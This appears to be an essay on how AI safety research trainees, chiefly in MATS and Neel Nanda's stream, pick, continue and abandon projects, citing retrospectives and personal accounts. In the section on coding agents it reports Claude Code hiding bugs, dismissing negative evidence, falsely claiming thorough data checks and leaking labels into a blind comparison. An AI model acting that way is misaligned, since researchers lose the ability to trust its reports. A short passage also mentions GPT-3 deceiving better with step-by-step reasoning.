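Pairs that Nanda admits to the in-person phase have often kept their sprint project. Drew, Kidd and Vaughan's *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 10 of his 30 trainees advanced that winter, and that the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. A year later, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) presented interim results from another continued sprint project. This pattern is compatible with his default of dropping projects, because he mostly accepts pairs whose sprints went well.

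Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had a two-week sprint that went well but later turned out to have misled them. They were studying whether sparse autoencoders make better probes, a question Nanda had proposed. *SAE Probing*, their write-up of the sprint, compared probes built on an autoencoder's components with ordinary methods on more than 60 datasets. The new probes beat the ordinary methods 27% of the time overall and 35% when training examples were scarce. They did better still when many of the training labels were wrong. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that the probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

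The pair kept going for several more months, and the advantage disappeared. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes promising results that repeatedly vanished once they had built a strong enough ordinary method for comparison. For example, the new probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token in a text instead of only the last one, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could do the same. The pair had also thought that only autoencoders could reveal certain flaws in a dataset, until Nanda suggested a simple check and they found the same flaws with ordinary probes.

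The ten-week illustration assumed that no bad project passes its test. In this case, a method that didn't work passed a two-week test, but the project still succeeded because either answer to its question would have been useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported the negative result and was published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A pair whose project needed the method to work would have had much less to show for those months.

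Daniel Tan's sprint in the training phase of Nanda's MATS 6.0 stream had a less clear result. He and Jacob Drori tried to extend a technique for tracing how an autoencoder's components work together. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) recalls that the project showed "signs of life" but ended up mediocre. He stayed in the field, looked for the mechanism behind refusals in a small model and found little. After about six months he left mechanistic interpretability and prepared to join Owain Evans's MATS stream, which studies models mostly through their behaviour. Tan says his findings weren't very good and had little influence on his views about specific questions. He thinks he got no further mainly because he didn't enjoy working on the field's basic methods.

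Jay Bailey, a software engineer, learned something similar about himself in Nanda's training phase in the winter of 2022–23. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, written around the start of 2024, he describes joining a teammate who already had a project idea and soon did most of the work. After a week, the teammate decided they should continue separately. Bailey had no idea what to do alone and gave up within days, while the teammate went on to join the program. Bailey now thinks the split was the best thing that could have happened to him, because he might otherwise have spent two months on research that didn't suit him.

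But he had already accepted six months of funding for a different interpretability project. He stayed with that project and eventually became useful by taking over some of his collaborator's engineering tasks. He had lost a few days by leaving the sprint, but the grant committed him to the field for half a year before he knew whether he was good at it.

### Weeks spent choosing a project

Some teams drop several ideas before they commit to one. *How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, describes three rounds of project selection in three weeks. The three writers were in MATS's second cohort, in summer 2022, mentored by John Wentworth, so they were not following Nanda's advice.

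They first wanted a general method for finding precise definitions of intuitive concepts, starting with simple ones such as roundness. They gave this up after reading a probability textbook and talking to the researcher Alex Turner. Next they planned to build a better version of information theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment, and they didn't have one. They chose their third idea, which was to compare a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning to see what makes a model behave more like an agent. But a commenter predicted they would never separate agency from everything else that training changes.

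Three weeks is a large part of a short program, but the two ideas might have taken up all of it if two conversations hadn't ended them. The team concluded that both projects had too little contact with reality because they could be tested mainly through other people's opinions. They wanted quick feedback and experiments that would be informative even if the hypothesis was wrong. They also stopped looking for the single most important problem, which they thought beginners couldn't identify, and instead looked for a clever way into any of several important ones.

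The group also became warier of praise. Wentworth had excited them by calling their first idea the best he had heard yet, but according to a footnote, he had heard few others by then, and those were worse. Imagining his reaction seems to have helped them more than his praise did. When they could think of no more rules for choosing projects, Chu put on a hat, pretended to be Wentworth and added five more within minutes.

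A more recent team spent even longer choosing a project. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026) describes the January to March 2026 cohort. Boyd Kane, who posts as beyarkay, worked with a teammate under Alex Turner, by then at Google DeepMind, and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. The pair explored ideas for about five of the 12 weeks, running small experiments to check whether they were viable. Kane doesn't mention Nanda's limits, and the mentors' usual practice is enough to explain the long search.

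Kane had the impression that most other teams took two weeks at most and looked at only one or two projects. Kane also guessed that most participants worked 10 to 12 hours a day, but later added that most of those asked had disagreed.

The team dropped many of their experiments at Thursday meetings, where they had just under an hour to show their mentors the week's results and plan the next week. Kane found it discouraging to learn there that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Through casual talk over dinner, the team also avoided pursuing two good ideas that other researchers were already working on. No experiment would have revealed that, and someone working alone might have found out only when the other group published.

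### Computing power and coding agents

A team can test more ideas in five weeks if it gets each result sooner. Kane had never used a graphics processor before MATS and at first ran experiments overnight. Kane then realised that 32 processors do as much computing in half an hour as two do in eight hours, and switched to using 32.

Within Nanda's two-day limit, a pair that waits eight hours for each result sees two results. With half-hour runs, they could see about 16, even if they spent half an hour thinking after each one. Shortening the wait this way works for experiments that split into many separate runs, such as trying the same training with different settings, but does little for a single long run in which each step depends on the last.

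It also takes money. MATS budgeted $1,000 per participant per week for computing, and Kane and the teammate requested another $3,000. A few participants who used reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 in three months. Kane had expected to pay for such research out of an ordinary salary but now thinks that is largely impossible. A newcomer without funding may therefore run far fewer trials in the same two days.

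Coding agents also sped up the work, but only to a point. Kane used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and settled on running two agents on separate experiments, sometimes with one or two more on small analyses. When Kane tried four full experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws because Kane couldn't keep them all in mind well enough to supervise the agents.

Some of Claude's mistakes could easily lead a researcher to continue with a bad idea or drop a good one. It dismissed negative evidence as noise, hid bugs, and claimed to have checked data thoroughly after looking at less than a tenth of it. When Kane asked for a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude often put the name of the behaviour in question in the file name, where the supposedly blind reviewer could read it. Kane was using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and expected the details to become outdated quickly. Stronger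 models have come out since.

Limited attention was also a problem for a participant in a three-month interpretability fellowship at Oxford in 2025. *Fellowship experience* (2025) describes working on three projects at once. The author first spent days on the fellowship and evenings on the other two projects, then tried longer blocks of time. Neither schedule worked well, and only one project, a paper the author was resubmitting, ended in a satisfactory state. The author had assumed that having several projects would make it possible to switch whenever one got stuck, but then got stuck on all of them. The author had opened Nanda's reading list but not started it, and was alternating between projects rather than dropping any. Still, the account is a reason to finish with one project before starting the next.

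### Projects that ended early

The most detailed public list of dropped projects is BorisTheBrave's *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025). It covers part of a sabbatical before MATS, when the author was working independently and had no regular mentor. The author describes having "failed fast", Nanda's phrase, but doesn't mention any time limits. *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* adds side projects from the author's time in MATS, where the main project was with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The last row of the table is one of these side projects.

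| Project | What the author tried | What came of it | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Looked for signs that a language model multiplies by using logarithms | Found a direction in the activations that tracks a number's logarithm, but no sign that the model relies on it | No reason stated; the author came to think that models probably don't multiply the way they add |
| Memorisation | Trained small models to memorise random true-or-false facts | They stored about two bits per parameter, which is a standard result | No reason stated; nothing else was conclusive |
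| New type of sparse autoencoder | Tested and modified a version that is much easier to train | Improved its reconstruction score by 10% | The author doubted that its components were good enough, and was busy with other work |
| Steering with capital letters | Tried to make chosen instructions more prominent to a model | Early promise, then failure on a more advanced model | A second attempt also failed, though the author still finds the idea plausible |

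Nanda had told the author that memorisation was a "cursed" problem, and Google DeepMind had already put considerable effort into it. The author tried anyway and found a partial explanation for why it is so hard. When a network memorises random facts, what it learns depends on coincidences among them, so there may be no meaningful structure to find. Nanda's warning seems to have been right. The account does not include the hours spent, so readers cannot judge whether the explanation was worth the time.

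The autoencoder project stopped while its score was still improving, whereas Nanda's team had pursued similar gains for much of 2024. In the capital-letters project, the author tried a different approach before dropping the problem, as Nanda recommends. The project may still have stopped too early, since the author thinks the right method exists.

Luis Miguel Montoya got a replication to work by persisting when he applied to Nanda's stream in August 2025. In *August Recap 2025*, Montoya (2025) describes spending about 18 of the 20 hours Nanda allows on the application task. He was trying to reproduce a study of models trained to play the word game Taboo, and his first results didn't match the published ones. He reread the original code and reran everything from scratch several times until they did, then added experiments of his own. He found the study through Nanda's application guide, but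 he doesn't say that he was following a rule when he continued. The published results gave him a good reason to continue that someone testing a new idea wouldn't have, because they showed that the method could work.

### Who writes these accounts

These accounts are self-selected, and most of the writers had achieved something by the time they published. Kane and the teammate had submitted a paper, Bailey had a job with the British government's AI task force, and BorisTheBrave had a place in MATS. Someone who dropped four projects, finished nothing and left the field has less reason to write about it. Bailey wrote partly to counter this bias, so that others whose plans had gone wrong could compare themselves with him.

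BorisTheBrave's list of failed projects leaves out the worst ones, since it includes only those that "still have something to say". One reader replied that these were hardly failures, since each had a write-up and code, and asked about the projects that had ended earlier. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda tells applicants that the typical scholar publishes at least one paper at a top venue as joint first author. That probably describes the few who reach the in-person phase, and it also leaves out the projects they dropped on the way.

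The accounts also can't show whether a decision to stop was right. Bailey is sure that leaving his sprint was for the best, but he is looking back from a job he likes, and he never tried staying.

He also describes a shelved idea that was later developed. In an earlier MATS cohort, he and another participant found that GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. They wrote this up within a day or two, but Owain Evans, then one of Bailey's mentors, asked them not to publish it in case it helped make models more capable. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, later showed an improved version at the international AI Safety Summit. It is rare to learn what a shelved idea could have become, but this one wasn't shelved for lack of promise, so it doesn't help much in estimating how often researchers misjudge an idea's promise.

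### How MATS measures research taste

Surveys of whole cohorts avoid some of this self-selection. MATS tries to develop participants' research taste, which it defines as including knowing "when to cease or pivot a line of research". In the winter of 2023–24, it asked participants to rate their taste from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the program. A 3 meant they were not often confident in deciding on their own when to stop and pivot. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions independently.

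Drew and colleagues report an average rise of 1.35 points. Halfway through, mentors gave their scholars an average of 7.2 for taste. The same rating covers designing proposals, noticing confusion and stopping at the right time, so scholars may have improved at the first two without getting better at leaving a bad project. MATS had no comparison group and didn't check the ratings against what scholars had dropped or continued.

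The retrospective contains one indirect hint about pivoting. The number of scholars who named their publication record as a career obstacle rose during the program in the previous cohort but fell in this one. The staff suggest that scholars in this cohort had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly", which matched what they had seen informally. But the two cohorts differed in other ways, and the staff did not count pivots in either.

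*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, a later survey, suggests that many projects need more time than the main program allows. It covers 36 scholars who stayed for about four more months. Almost all had wanted to continue because they felt their research had only just gained momentum after ten weeks. About three quarters eventually published their work in some form, including blog posts and code. *My MATS Summer 2023 experience* describes work under Ethan Perez that continued from June 2023 until about March 2024, when the paper was submitted.

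An extension makes a long search for a project less risky. Kane's team spent five of its first 12 weeks exploring and submitted its paper during an extension. But MATS accepted 72% of applicants to its 2024 extension, so a scholar still looking for a project in week five can't count on the extra months.
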